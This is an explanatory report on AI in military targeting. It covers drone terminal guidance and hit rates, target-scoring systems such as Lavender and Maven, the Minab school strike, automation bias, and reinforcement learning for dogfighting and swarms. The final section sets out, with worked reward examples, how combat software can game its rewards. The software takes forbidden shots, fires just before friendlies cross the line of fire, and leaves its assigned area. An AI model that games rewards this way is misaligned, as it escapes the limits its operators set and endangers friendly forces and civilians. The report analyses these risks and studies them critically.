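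Terminal guidance is mainly used to counter jamming. According to CSIS, Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that drown out radio signals within 200 to 300 metres, so a pilot loses control just as the drone closes in. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks the target before the drone reaches the jammer's range, and the software finds the same patch of the image in each new frame and steers the drone towards it.

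If the radio link fails after the pilot has marked a vehicle, nobody can call off the drone's dive when a child walks into view. The tracking software may also switch from the marked vehicle to a similar one beside it. The software follows a patch of the image without needing to classify what it shows, so it can follow a bus as easily as a tank.

Trench Art, a military newsletter, reports that small quadcopters began getting AI guidance on a large scale in 2025 and that longer-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026. The main alternative to AI guidance is a fibre-optic cable that unspools behind the drone and carries the pilot's signals, which jammers cannot block. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that cable-guided drones now make up 70 per cent of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. The cable can snag and limits how the drone can turn, but it lets the pilot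 keep watching and steer away until impact, which is an advantage for civilians.

### Hit rates in Ukraine

CSIS reports that AI guidance raises the share of successful drone strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. It bases this on several people from different military organisations and companies, who agreed that the figures were correct. Some of those companies sell the guidance systems. A Ukrainian official had earlier forecast a similar figure, telling Reuters in 2024 that AI-operated drones could reach about 80 per cent, according to The Christian Science Monitor. The people CSIS interviewed may have measured the improvement, or they may have been repeating a common expectation.

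The starting point also depends on who is flying. The same official put most units at 30 to 50 per cent and new pilots as low as 10 per cent, so a comparison that starts from 10–20 per cent overstates the gain for a skilled crew.

The clearest record of how drones perform without AI guidance comes from Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who served for six months with one Ukrainian drone unit and counted its results. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) reports that 43 per cent of flights hit the intended target and detonated. The figure falls to between 20 and 30 per cent if it includes missions the unit had to decline because of weather, faults or interference. Enemy jamming brought down 31 per cent of the flights.

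These numbers allow a rough check on the CSIS figure. If terminal guidance had saved every drone that the team lost to enemy jamming, and those drones had then succeeded as often as the others, the hit rate would have risen from 43 to about 62 per cent. If every one of them had hit, it would have reached 74 per cent. The software can't fix a dead battery or a faulty warhead, so 70–80 per cent is possible only if it also prevents many other failures, such as losing the signal behind a hill or missing a moving target.

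The HX-2 has the most detailed public results of any AI-guided drone, but they conflict. United24 Media reported that it scored 17 hits in 17 launches in a German trial and, citing Axios, that 17 drones scored 15 hits and two near-misses in a US Army exercise in Lithuania. At the front in Ukraine, it hit its target five times out of 14, according to Militarnyi's summary of a report in the German newspaper *WELT* about a Ukrainian document. According to the document, the poor results were due more to unstable video, limited ability to acquire targets and awkward touch controls than to Russian air defences.

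Helsing disputes that the HX-2 performs poorly. It says the drone has consistently scored "very close to or of 100%" in military tests, as quoted in Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders*, and that the unit which tested it at the front asked for more than 1,000 others. The Defense Post, citing Bloomberg's account of an internal German military presentation, reports that some of the HX-2s tested in Ukraine lacked the components for AI terminal guidance. The five hits in 14 flights may therefore partly reflect drones without that guidance, and 14 flights are too few to tell a poor weapon from a fairly good one.

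Results at the front have differed from those on the ranges. A DW reporter watched a crew near Pokrovsk choose a clear day for an HX-2 flight. The motor failed to start at first, and after take-off clouds moved in and the crew had to abort. On a later flight in better weather, the crew hit a lorry. The unit's senior sergeant told DW that an earlier, simpler Helsing drone had also started badly, but had hit more than half its targets in the area after the company improved it. His figure is probably a more realistic guide to how AI-guided drones perform at the front than one close to 100 per cent, though it is also one man's estimate.

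A hit in these figures means that the drone reached whatever the pilot or the software had picked, so none of them measures whether the target was the right one. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot credits AI guidance with a strike from 20 kilometres away on "what appeared to be" a Russian tank. If it had been a tractor, the strike would still have counted as a hit unless somebody noticed the mistake afterwards.

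### The comparison with human error

Supporters of AI targeting reply, correctly, that people make mistakes too. Jajcay writes that even experienced pilots routinely miss and fly into trees and power lines. Pilots get tired, and CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds, long enough for a moving lorry to leave the spot where the pilot saw it. Software that only steers may well reduce such errors, and could spare people nearby whom a stray drone would have hit.

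Choosing the wrong target is a different kind of error, and people make it even when they have plenty of time. On 29 August 2021, US personnel followed a white Toyota around Kabul for about eight hours, believing its driver worked for Islamic State. He actually worked for an American aid organisation. The drone strike that followed killed ten civilians, including seven children.

Human operators sometimes attack civilians deliberately. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russian drone pilots in southern Ukraine have hit plainly civilian targets so often that people call the practice a "human safari", and that a United Nations inquiry concluded it amounted to war crimes and crimes against humanity. These pilots could see whom they were about to hit. A detector has no intent of its own, but it would not stop a commander who wanted to kill civilians. CSIS describes one Ukrainian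 system whose model has categories for civilian cars and minivans. An army could use these categories either to avoid such vehicles or to target them.

Cases like these show that people err and commit crimes, but they don't provide an error rate to compare with a detector's. A fair test would give drone pilots and a detector the same footage, with civilians and decoys in it, under the same time pressure. The testers would need to know what every object was, and would count missed targets separately from objects wrongly identified as targets. No public test of military target recognition seems to have done this; Liezenga and Stein both compared detectors with other detectors.

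Such a test should also include people working with a detector, since on the HX-2 the software proposes a target and the pilot confirms it. The combination could be better than either alone, but it could also be little better than the software, because people tend to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. Wood and colleagues list this habit, called automation bias, among the risks of decision aids.

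Even if people and software made errors at the same rate, software would be more likely to repeat the same error across many weapons. A pilot who mistakes a barn for a bunker may be the only one in the unit to do so, but 1,000 drones running the same model will all tend to misidentify the same kind of barn until somebody notices and retrains the model. Human errors can also spread when many crews act on one false report, but a pilot who arrives and sees a farmyard can still turn back.

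## Training models to propose people and places as targets

From the air, a fighter in ordinary clothes looks like a civilian, and a flat used as a command post looks like any other flat. Armed forces search for these targets using records such as phone calls, movements, contacts and satellite images. Software ranks people or buildings by how closely their records resemble those of known targets, and a human approves or rejects each one.

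A kill limit would not restrict a system that only proposes targets, because a human authorises every strike. Civilians' safety therefore depends on how well that human checks each proposed target.

### From known members to a strike

Analysts start with people they already believe belong to an armed group. A program collects measurable facts, called features, about these people and everyone else in the database, such as whom they call, how often they change phones and where they spend the night. During training, a model learns which combinations of features are more common among the suspected members, and it then gives everyone a score. Commanders set a cut-off, and anyone who scores above it goes on a list. A human checks the name, other staff find out where the person is, and an aircraft or drone carries out the strike.

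Nobody has a list of confirmed civilians to compare with the known members, so engineers may have to treat everyone else as unlabelled. If the model gives a baker a high score, the baker may be a secret member or the score may be wrong. Analysts have to investigate the baker to find out, although the software was supposed to save them that work.

Features can also stop distinguishing fighters from civilians during a war. Frequent changes of phone and address may indicate a fighter in hiding, but families who have fled repeatedly also change address and borrow phones.

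Lowering the cut-off lengthens the list, but the extra names are usually less reliable than those already on it. In an invented example, 30,000 of a territory's million adults belong to an armed group. A high cut-off produces 16,000 names, of which 15,000 are members, so precision is 94 per cent. A lower cut-off produces 34,000 names, of which 24,000 are members, so precision falls to 71 per cent. Only half of the 18,000 added names are members, but a commander who hears only the 71 per cent figure would not know that.

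In 2015 The Intercept published leaked slides about one such system, the US National Security Agency's SKYNET, which looked for al-Qaeda couriers in the phone records of about 55 million people in Pakistan. It gave a very high score to Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist who had interviewed al-Qaeda leaders. At a cut-off that missed half the known couriers, the best version wrongly flagged 0.008 per cent of other people, or about 4,400 out of 55 million. The slides do not show whether any strike followed.

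### Israel's Lavender

Most public information about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham. Two linked Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, published their account in April 2024. The account is testimony and includes no model or list that outsiders could test.

According to the officers, the army trained Lavender on information about known militants and then used it to score residents of Gaza from 1 to 100. They said the resulting list contained 37,000 people (Fortune, 2024). A source who worked with the training team said some of the data came from the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whose staff the source did not consider militants. The source believed this made the system more likely to select civilians (quoted by GZERO Media).

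Abraham reported that intelligence staff had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and judged 90 per cent of them correct. Officers then accepted an error rate of 10 per cent, which on a list of 37,000 would mean about 3,700 people wrongly listed. That number assumes the sample was representative and depends on how the checkers defined a member. Hamas ran Gaza's civil government as well as an armed wing, so a checker who counted a police clerk as a member would have marked that name correct.

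One officer defended the trade-off, telling Abraham that "in war, there is no time to incriminate every target", according to Common Dreams. This argument has some force when a delay would leave a fighter free to shoot, but much less when the suspect is asleep at home, where the officers say the army often struck.

The officers said that in the early weeks of the war, the army let them adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence behind them. According to an extract in Longreads (2024), one source described the human reviewers as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. Such a check would miss a man listed by mistake, such as an ambulance driver with a militant's old phone.

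The Conversation describes two other systems used alongside Lavender: Habsora (Hebrew for "Gospel"), which proposes buildings as targets, and Where's Daddy?, which alerts the military when a person on the list returns home. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four Israeli digital tools and concluded that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. Phone tracking is a weak point because the estimated position may be wrong or somebody else may be carrying the phone.

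Nordot reports that the officers also said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a low-ranking member and as many as 100 in a strike on a commander. Even if the army identified every target correctly, ten strikes on low-ranking members could kill 200 civilians and stay within these limits. Abraham's article, archived in the AI Incident Database, adds that software miscalculated the number of civilians in homes.

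Some evidence does not depend on these six officers. In 2021 the head of an Israeli intelligence unit published a book, *The Human-Machine Team*, under a pseudonym. It called for a machine to remove the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, as quoted in coverage of the investigation reposted by Progressive Hub. The Guardian later reported on a recorded 2023 talk in which an Israeli intelligence colonel said the army had used machine learning in Gaza in 2021 to find more members of a group from a few known ones. In December 2024 The New York Times reported, partly from military records, that an order of 7 October 2023 let officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike.

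This evidence supports the officers' account of the method and of the allowance for junior members, but doesn't confirm the error rate or the 20-second figure.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system that "identifies terrorist operatives", The Washington Times (2024) reported. In its statement, which The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the military described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Days later a military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, defended using Lavender to collect and analyse information about suspected Hamas targets, according to UPI (2024).

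Both sides therefore agree that Lavender held information about suspects and that humans authorised the strikes. They disagree about whether software judged who was a suspect, and about how carefully people checked. The colonel's talk makes the broad denial hard to accept, unless the army had dropped the technique by the time of the war.

The claim about 20-second reviews is weaker because it is one officer's description of a personal habit. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a Washington Post investigation and think early reports of seconds-long reviews were probably wrong. They think the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. Reviews could still have been short, because a commander who accepts a 10 per cent error rate has little reason to demand long ones. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in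 Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reasonably concludes that outsiders can't fully verify the claims without access to the systems.

### The Maven Smart System and language models

The main American equivalent is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other data, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Staff can plan a strike in a single program by clicking and dragging. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the system can also suggest targets, help rank them and compare the fuel and munitions each strike would need.

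The clearest benefit of using AI to propose targets is speed. Kahn and colleagues cite research on the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, where about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. A smaller staff also leaves fewer people who might notice a mistake.

There is less evidence about accuracy. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. In that data, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. Image recognition has improved since then, so these figures are a poor guide to the system in 2026.

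Language models, which are trained on text and can answer questions about it, have a separate role. Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, scanned and summarised documents and passed the results to Maven. The Texas Orator (2026) places this use between 2024 and March 2026, though it is a student publication and weak evidence for exact dates. By March 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon were publicly disputing the company's conditions on military use.

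Accounts differ on whether Claude also picked targets. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. American officials told The New York Times (2026) that Claude did not directly create targets but helped identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The officials knew more about the system, but they also had reasons to play down its role. The figure of 1,000 matches the number of targets US and Israeli forces struck that day, so somebody may have confused the targets struck with those the software proposed.

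In practice, summarising can come close to selecting. If a one-page summary of 300 pages on a compound omits a line about a school, an analyst who reads only the summary cannot tell that anything is missing. No public evidence indicates that this happened in Iran.

### The strikes on Iran

*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours of beginning their attack on 28 February 2026. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck by US forces in the first 38 days. A thousand targets a day averages one every 86 seconds, but reviewers may have had longer for each because many people worked in parallel and American analysts had compiled much of the list over decades.

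One of the first day's strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, killing more than 150 people, including an estimated 120 children. Many critics immediately blamed AI.

The evidence published since then points mainly to outdated information. The school stood within a Revolutionary Guard compound. Former military officials told Albergotti that the compound would have been on a list people had prepared in advance, and that people would have reviewed it again in the last day or two before the strike. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, and the school appeared in Iranian business listings. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but nobody saw the note because the military's systems did not share data.

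The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a more damaging account that three sources gave CNN. They said the Pentagon's target-development software had repeatedly displayed warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that senior officials ignored them for "expediency". Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake, since a closer look at satellite pictures or an internet search could have revealed the school. That may be right, but if CNN's sources are correct, officials had already ignored warnings from software.

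The claim that AI chose the school therefore has little support. *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, from heise online, also reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive part. It is harder to rule out that AI contributed by speeding up targeting. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that the military added hundreds of locations to its potential target lists in the weeks before the attack. That would have left reviewers less time for each one. Nobody has shown that AI proposed those locations, or that adding them kept reviewers from checking the school.

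Most of these accounts come from unnamed officials, some of whom may prefer to blame an old database rather than a new weapon system. In July, members of Congress demanded the findings of the Pentagon's own inquiry, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). By October, the Pentagon planned to withhold the findings until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike and that it was a war crime.

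Judging whether these systems make targeting safer overall takes evidence from more than one strike. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) looked at Somalia, where US forces made early use of Project Maven's image recognition. Civilian harm rose after they introduced the software, and Shabibi found no evidence that it had reduced the harm. Maven may not have caused the rise, because Washington also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017. Still, the findings count against confident claims that AI targeting spares civilians.

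### Human approval as a safeguard

Armed forces often answer criticism of these systems by pointing to the human who approves each target. Critics worry that automation bias will lead that person to approve whatever the software suggests.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested for this bias in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten pictured aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After most answers, the cadet received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, who had taken the same test in 2022.

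In the easier trials with AI advice, the AI led cadets to switch to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice, the researchers' statistical model gives rates of about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45 per cent of the time, which would make distrust a bigger problem than trust. That figure is probably inflated. It covers 516 cadet trials, close to the number of easier trials in which cadets would have received AI advice (236 cadets × 5 trials × 4/9, or about 524), so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct answer. A cadet who then kept that answer had not rejected the advice.

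Rejecting a system's correct advice can kill people. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew decided otherwise.

The cadets' low error rate is encouraging, but the AI's mistakes were easier to catch in the test than they would be on a target list. The cadets could see the wings and tail, whereas a reviewer who receives only a name and a score has nothing to check the machine's answer against. The AI in the test was also wrong about half the time. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more errors like the cadets' when automation is consistently accurate, so a reviewer may check a name less carefully after approving several correct ones.

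Motivation also affects automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks close to their own jobs.

If 100 names on a list of 1,000 were wrong, reviewers who had independent evidence and performed like the cadets would approve about eight of them. Reviewers who checked only whether each target was a man would remove only the women, so if 20 of the 100 were women, 80 wrong names would remain. In either case, an army could truthfully say that a human had approved every target.

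Re-authorisation under a kill limit has the same weakness. If an operator approves three more attacks without finding out what the first three hit, the limit adds a delay but little protection.

### Limiting the rate of approvals

An army could slow the process by capping how many targets each reviewer may approve, for instance at two an hour. Ten people working eight-hour shifts could review 37,000 names in under three days at 20 seconds each, but would need 231 days at half an hour each.

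Commanders would then have to decide which names to send for review first. If they started with the highest-scoring names, the doubtful ones near the cut-off might never reach a reviewer. In the invented example of the armed group, stopping after the first 16,000 names would keep precision at 94 per cent, even if the reviewers caught no mistakes.

The drawback is delay, because a missile launcher may move or fire before its turn comes. A workable rule would therefore need an exemption for urgent threats, and commanders under pressure would be tempted to call everything urgent. Delay may matter less for targets that stay in one place. Steven Feldstein, a former US official at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that "leaders have conflated speed/scale with military victory" in wars such as the one with Iran.

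Armies could also get around a cap on each reviewer's approvals by adding reviewers. Approving 1,000 targets at half an hour each takes 500 hours, and the US military could easily provide the 63 people needed to do that in eight-hour shifts. A cap on the whole army's daily approvals would be harder to avoid, but it would also stop well-checked strikes once the army reached it.

Extra time helps only if reviewers use it and have evidence to examine. At Minab, a slower pace would have saved the school only if someone had compared old pictures with new ones. A rule blocking approval when the evidence was more than a year old would have addressed that mistake more directly, provided officials could not dismiss the block as they reportedly dismissed the warnings.

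An army could test whether its reviewers were really checking the files by adding those of known civilians to the queue and counting how many the reviewers approved. A safeguard would stop the civilians' files from going any further.

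## Training in simulated combat

A model can learn to recognise a fighter aircraft from labelled pictures, but it cannot learn to dogfight that way, because a dogfight takes thousands of small steering decisions and nobody can label the right choice for each one. Engineers therefore use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a numerical score called a reward. The training takes place in a simulator because the software's early mistakes would destroy real aircraft.

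### How the software learns to fight

In 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held a contest called AlphaDogfight, in which software from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters against each other. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes Lockheed Martin's entry, which came second.

Fifty times per simulated second, the simulator gave the software the state of the fight, including the position, speed and direction of both aircraft and the damage each had taken. The software then chose settings for the throttle and the controls that roll, pitch and turn the aircraft, and the simulator calculated the next state. A fight lasted up to five minutes, or 15,000 choices. An aircraft did damage for as long as it kept its nose pointed almost exactly at its opponent from the right distance. The simulator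 did not model bullets.

A policy is a function that turns a state into an action. At first it acts more or less at random. Over many fights, a training program adjusts the policy's weights so that actions that tended to lead to a higher total reward become more likely.

Untrained software might never score a hit by chance, and would then have nothing to learn from. The Lockheed team therefore added smaller rewards based on advice from fighter pilots, such as one for getting behind the opponent, and penalties for flying too low or letting the opponent aim. The software first fought easy opponents that followed a script. Once it was winning more than half its fights, the team added harder ones, including earlier versions of the software itself. The final version had three policies with different fighting styles and a fourth that switched between them. Each of the three took up to a month to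 train.

### The price of a forbidden shot

A simple reward for a combat simulator might be:

reward = (10 × hits on the enemy) − (10 × hits taken) − (5 × forbidden shots)

A forbidden shot could be one fired while a friendly aircraft is in the line of fire. If the shot still hits the enemy, the software gains 10 points for the hit and loses 5 for taking a forbidden shot. The net gain of 5 points means that training makes such shots more likely.

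The software will take a forbidden shot whenever the expected gain exceeds the penalty. Raising the penalty to 12 would turn the gain of 5 into a loss of 2, but only if the shot affected nothing else. If a surviving enemy would have an 80 per cent chance of hitting back, destroying it also avoids an expected loss of 8, so the shot gains 18 points before the penalty and 6 after it. To rule out forbidden shots, the penalty would have to exceed everything such a shot could gain, including later in the fight.

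Lockheed's team penalised low flying when it trained each policy in its software, because an aircraft that dropped below 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) lost the fight. The penalty did not always work, and Pope and colleagues mention that one opponent still forced many such losses. They also had to apply the penalty again when training the fourth policy, because switching between policies that had each learned to stay high could still take the aircraft too low.

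Much larger penalties can teach the software not to fire at all. Suppose that early in training one shot in five hits the enemy and one in five is forbidden. The average shot earns 1 point with a penalty of 5 but loses 18 with a penalty of 100, so the easiest way to improve the score is to stop firing. The software then gets no more examples of good shots and may never learn to make them. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) reports a milder version of this in simulated battles between groups of aircraft, where a penalty for hitting friendly aircraft reduced such hits but led to more draws.

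Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) prove in *Position*, a paper on machine learning in general, that there may be no right penalty in between. Their proof uses a curve, but an invented example with three styles of fighting shows the same thing. The rule is at most one forbidden shot in 100 fights. The table gives totals for 100 fights and leaves out hits taken.

| Style | Hits | Forbidden shots | Reward, penalty 5 | Reward, penalty 250 | Reward, penalty 400 |
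|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never fires | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 20 | 1 | 195 | −50 | −200 |
| Reckless | 90 | 3 | 885 | 150 | −300 |

Only the careful style follows the rule and still hits any targets, but no penalty makes it score best. The reckless style scores best when the penalty is below 300, and never firing scores best when it is above 300.

Even when a suitable penalty exists, finding it can take many attempts. Ramirez and colleagues describe an image-classification task for which it took seven training runs. If a dogfighting policy also needed seven runs, each lasting up to a month, the search could take more than half a year.

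Some researchers recommend building the limit itself into the training. Engineers specify, for example, at most one forbidden shot in 100 fights, and the training program raises the penalty for forbidden shots while the software exceeds that limit and lowers it when the software is well within it. In the researchers' own example, a version of this method found the solution that no fixed penalty could reach. The rule is also easier to check, because anyone can see that raising the limit from one forbidden shot to three weakens it, whereas cutting a penalty from 400 to 250 looks like a routine adjustment.

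A limit used in training applies to the average over simulated fights, and Ramirez and colleagues accept that a model that meets the limit in training may exceed it on new data. Such a limit is therefore not a hard constraint, meaning a rule that the weapon's other software cannot override or trade off against success. A hard constraint has to operate during the flight, for example through a separate monitor that blocks a forbidden shot no matter how highly the policy rates it.

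What the software learns also depends on how the simulator detects a violation. Suppose the simulator checks the line of fire only at the instant the software fires. The software could then collect the full reward by firing just before a friendly aircraft crosses the line. The simulator would record no violation, even if the bullets hit the friendly aircraft. The software could learn to do this without any intent to cheat, because the reward doesn't include the purpose of the rule.

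### From the simulator to a real F-16

Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, won AlphaDogfight, and its software then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a virtual-reality simulator. According to the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, the software flew straight at its opponents while firing and turned away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet (30 metres) of a collision. US pilots in training must normally stay at least 500 feet apart and may not attack head-on, partly because a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the wreckage. The contest rewarded damage to the opponent, so the software's training did not reward following these rules.

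The result was an advance in software but weak evidence about real combat. According to The Next Web (2020), DARPA's manager for the contest said the AI could have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" of the simulation. The software also received its opponent's exact position at every moment, because the simulator added no sensor errors.

Pope and colleagues found that running their finished software on a different type of graphics chip changed its outputs by about one part in a million. The differences built up over thousands of steps and sometimes turned a win into a loss in a simulated fight. The team fixed this by rounding the numbers. A real aircraft has much larger sources of error, such as gusts of wind and delayed sensor readings.

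DARPA next moved to the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified so that software can fly it. Four organisations flew their software on it in December 2022. One was Shield AI, which had bought Heron the year before, according to The Aviationist's *Artificial Intelligence Successfully Piloted The X-62 VISTA* (2023). The opponents and weapons were simulated, and a safety pilot sat on board. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme's manager reported no major problems but "some differences" from the simulator.

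The team had trained this software in "billions" of simulations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The software consistently beat human pilots in the simulator, where no rule stopped it from turning hard enough to break a real aircraft. Some of those wins may therefore have relied on manoeuvres no F-16 could survive. The team added such a rule before the live dogfights.

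In September 2023 the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two jets often came within 2,000 feet of each other. Neither fired a weapon at the other. The US Air Force has classified the results. Safety pilots on the X-62A could switch off the AI but never had to during the dogfights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's announcement *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*.

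These flights are also the best public evidence that software can learn to follow rules about when to shoot. According to DefenseScoop (2024), the Pentagon said the team had trained and tested the AI for compliance with combat training rules, including "clear avenues of fire". DARPA said the AI broke none of the training rules during the campaign, according to FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. That is encouraging, but a short campaign can easily miss a rare fault. Software that broke a rule in one dogfight out of 100 would still have about an 82 per cent chance of completing 20 dogfights without a violation.

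The two jets exchanged data throughout the 2023 dogfights, according to TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’*, so the X-62A did not have to find its opponent by itself, as it would against an enemy. The Air Force addressed this in April 2026, when the AI used an infrared sensor on the X-62A to find and intercept a T-38 training jet 27 times in eight flights. An intercept brings the fighter into position near another aircraft, which is only part of an attack. One training jet in clear airspace is also much easier to intercept than several enemies using decoys.

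That same month, the test school tried out safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Kohler does not say how well they worked. Rules like these could work as hard constraints if the AI cannot override them.

### Drones that fire missiles

The US Air Force wants to use this kind of autonomy in collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside piloted fighters. It has ordered two types into production, Anduril's FQ-44 and General Atomics' FQ-42, and plans to buy at least 500 by 2032, according to Rogoway (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*. Test versions of both have fired a real air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert, Anduril's in mid-2026 and General Atomics' in November.

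The tests used real missiles but simulated targets. *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (U.S. Air Force) describes the target in the first test as "a digital target", meaning one that existed only as data. The November test also used a digital target, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026). The firings showed that an operator's command could reach the drone and launch a missile safely, but they could not show whether the drone would find a real enemy aircraft or distinguish it from an airliner.

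Anduril, quoted by TWZ, says its Lattice software received the target's track, an operator ordered the drone to attack that target, and the drone fired. A drone used this way is not an autonomous weapon, because a human chooses each attack. The Air Force says these drones "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human operator may decide to release a weapon.

The scope of that promise depends on how specific the human's decision has to be. In the same announcement, General Dale White said the drones can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The human still chooses the target if the parameters are limited to one aircraft that the pilot has identified, but if they cover any hostile aircraft in an area for the next ten minutes, the software chooses it, and the drone becomes an autonomous weapon without any change to its hardware. The announcement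 does not specify how broad the parameters may be.

TWZ reports that the Air Force expects humans to stay at least "on the loop", which usually means supervising a system and being able to intervene, and that control arrangements will probably evolve as operators come to trust the drones. Operators will have less attention for the drones if they are also flying a fighter. *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the Air Force had controlled an Anduril drone from an F-22 in flight. The drones' first large exercise with crewed aircraft will be Emerald Flag, according to *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026). The exercise should give a better idea of how many drones one busy pilot can supervise.

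### Training a swarm

The X-62A flights and the two missile firings each tested one uncrewed or AI-flown aircraft. Shield AI and Anduril also sell software, called Hivemind and Lattice respectively, for coordinating groups of drones. In a drone swarm, the drones adjust to one another without a human steering each one, and the swarm's behaviour is much harder to predict than a single aircraft's.

If each drone can choose from ten manoeuvres at each step, five drones have 100,000 possible combinations and ten drones have 10 billion. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of them.

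Selmonaj and colleagues explain that training several aircraft together is difficult because the best action for each depends on what the others do, and they all change their behaviour as they learn. One aircraft may learn to attack from the left because its partner always attacks from the right, and then get in the way when the partner's habits change. To reduce this problem, the researchers trained the aircraft together using information about the whole battle, but let each one use only its own observations when it fought. Their simulator kept every aircraft at the same altitude and gave exact information about the enemy, so it left out much of what would disrupt a real group.

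Designers must also decide whether to reward each aircraft or the whole team. In informal tests, *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) found that aircraft with individual rewards pursued conflicting goals and left their formation uncovered, so the researchers switched to a team reward. A team reward improves teamwork but provides less information about what each aircraft did. Suppose ten drones score nine hits and one drone fires a forbidden shot. Under the reward described earlier, every drone receives the team's score of 85 points, including the one that broke the rule. Over many fights, training can still discourage forbidden shots, but the signal is weaker than if only that drone had lost points.

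A group can also develop tactics that nobody specified. In *DRG-MAPPO* (2026), another simulation study of air combat, several aircraft learned to concentrate their fire on one enemy, although they were not specifically rewarded for it. The researchers consider this a strength of their method because they did not have to design a reward for each tactic. Concentrated fire is useful against a dangerous opponent, but it could also make a mistake worse. If the eight loitering munitions sent to destroy artillery had learned to attack together, three of them might dive on a tractor that looked like a gun, instead of one. Testing a single munition would not reveal this behaviour, because it appears only in a group.

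Testing each drone separately can miss dangerous interactions. Two drones that each keep a clear line of fire when flying alone might turn towards the same gap when flying together and end up in front of each other's guns.

The reward in *DRG-MAPPO* also includes a fixed penalty for leaving the area of operations. An officer who sets such an area expects a weapon to stay inside it. A swarm trained with that penalty and no other constraint could learn to leave whenever the reward for kills outside the area exceeded the penalty.

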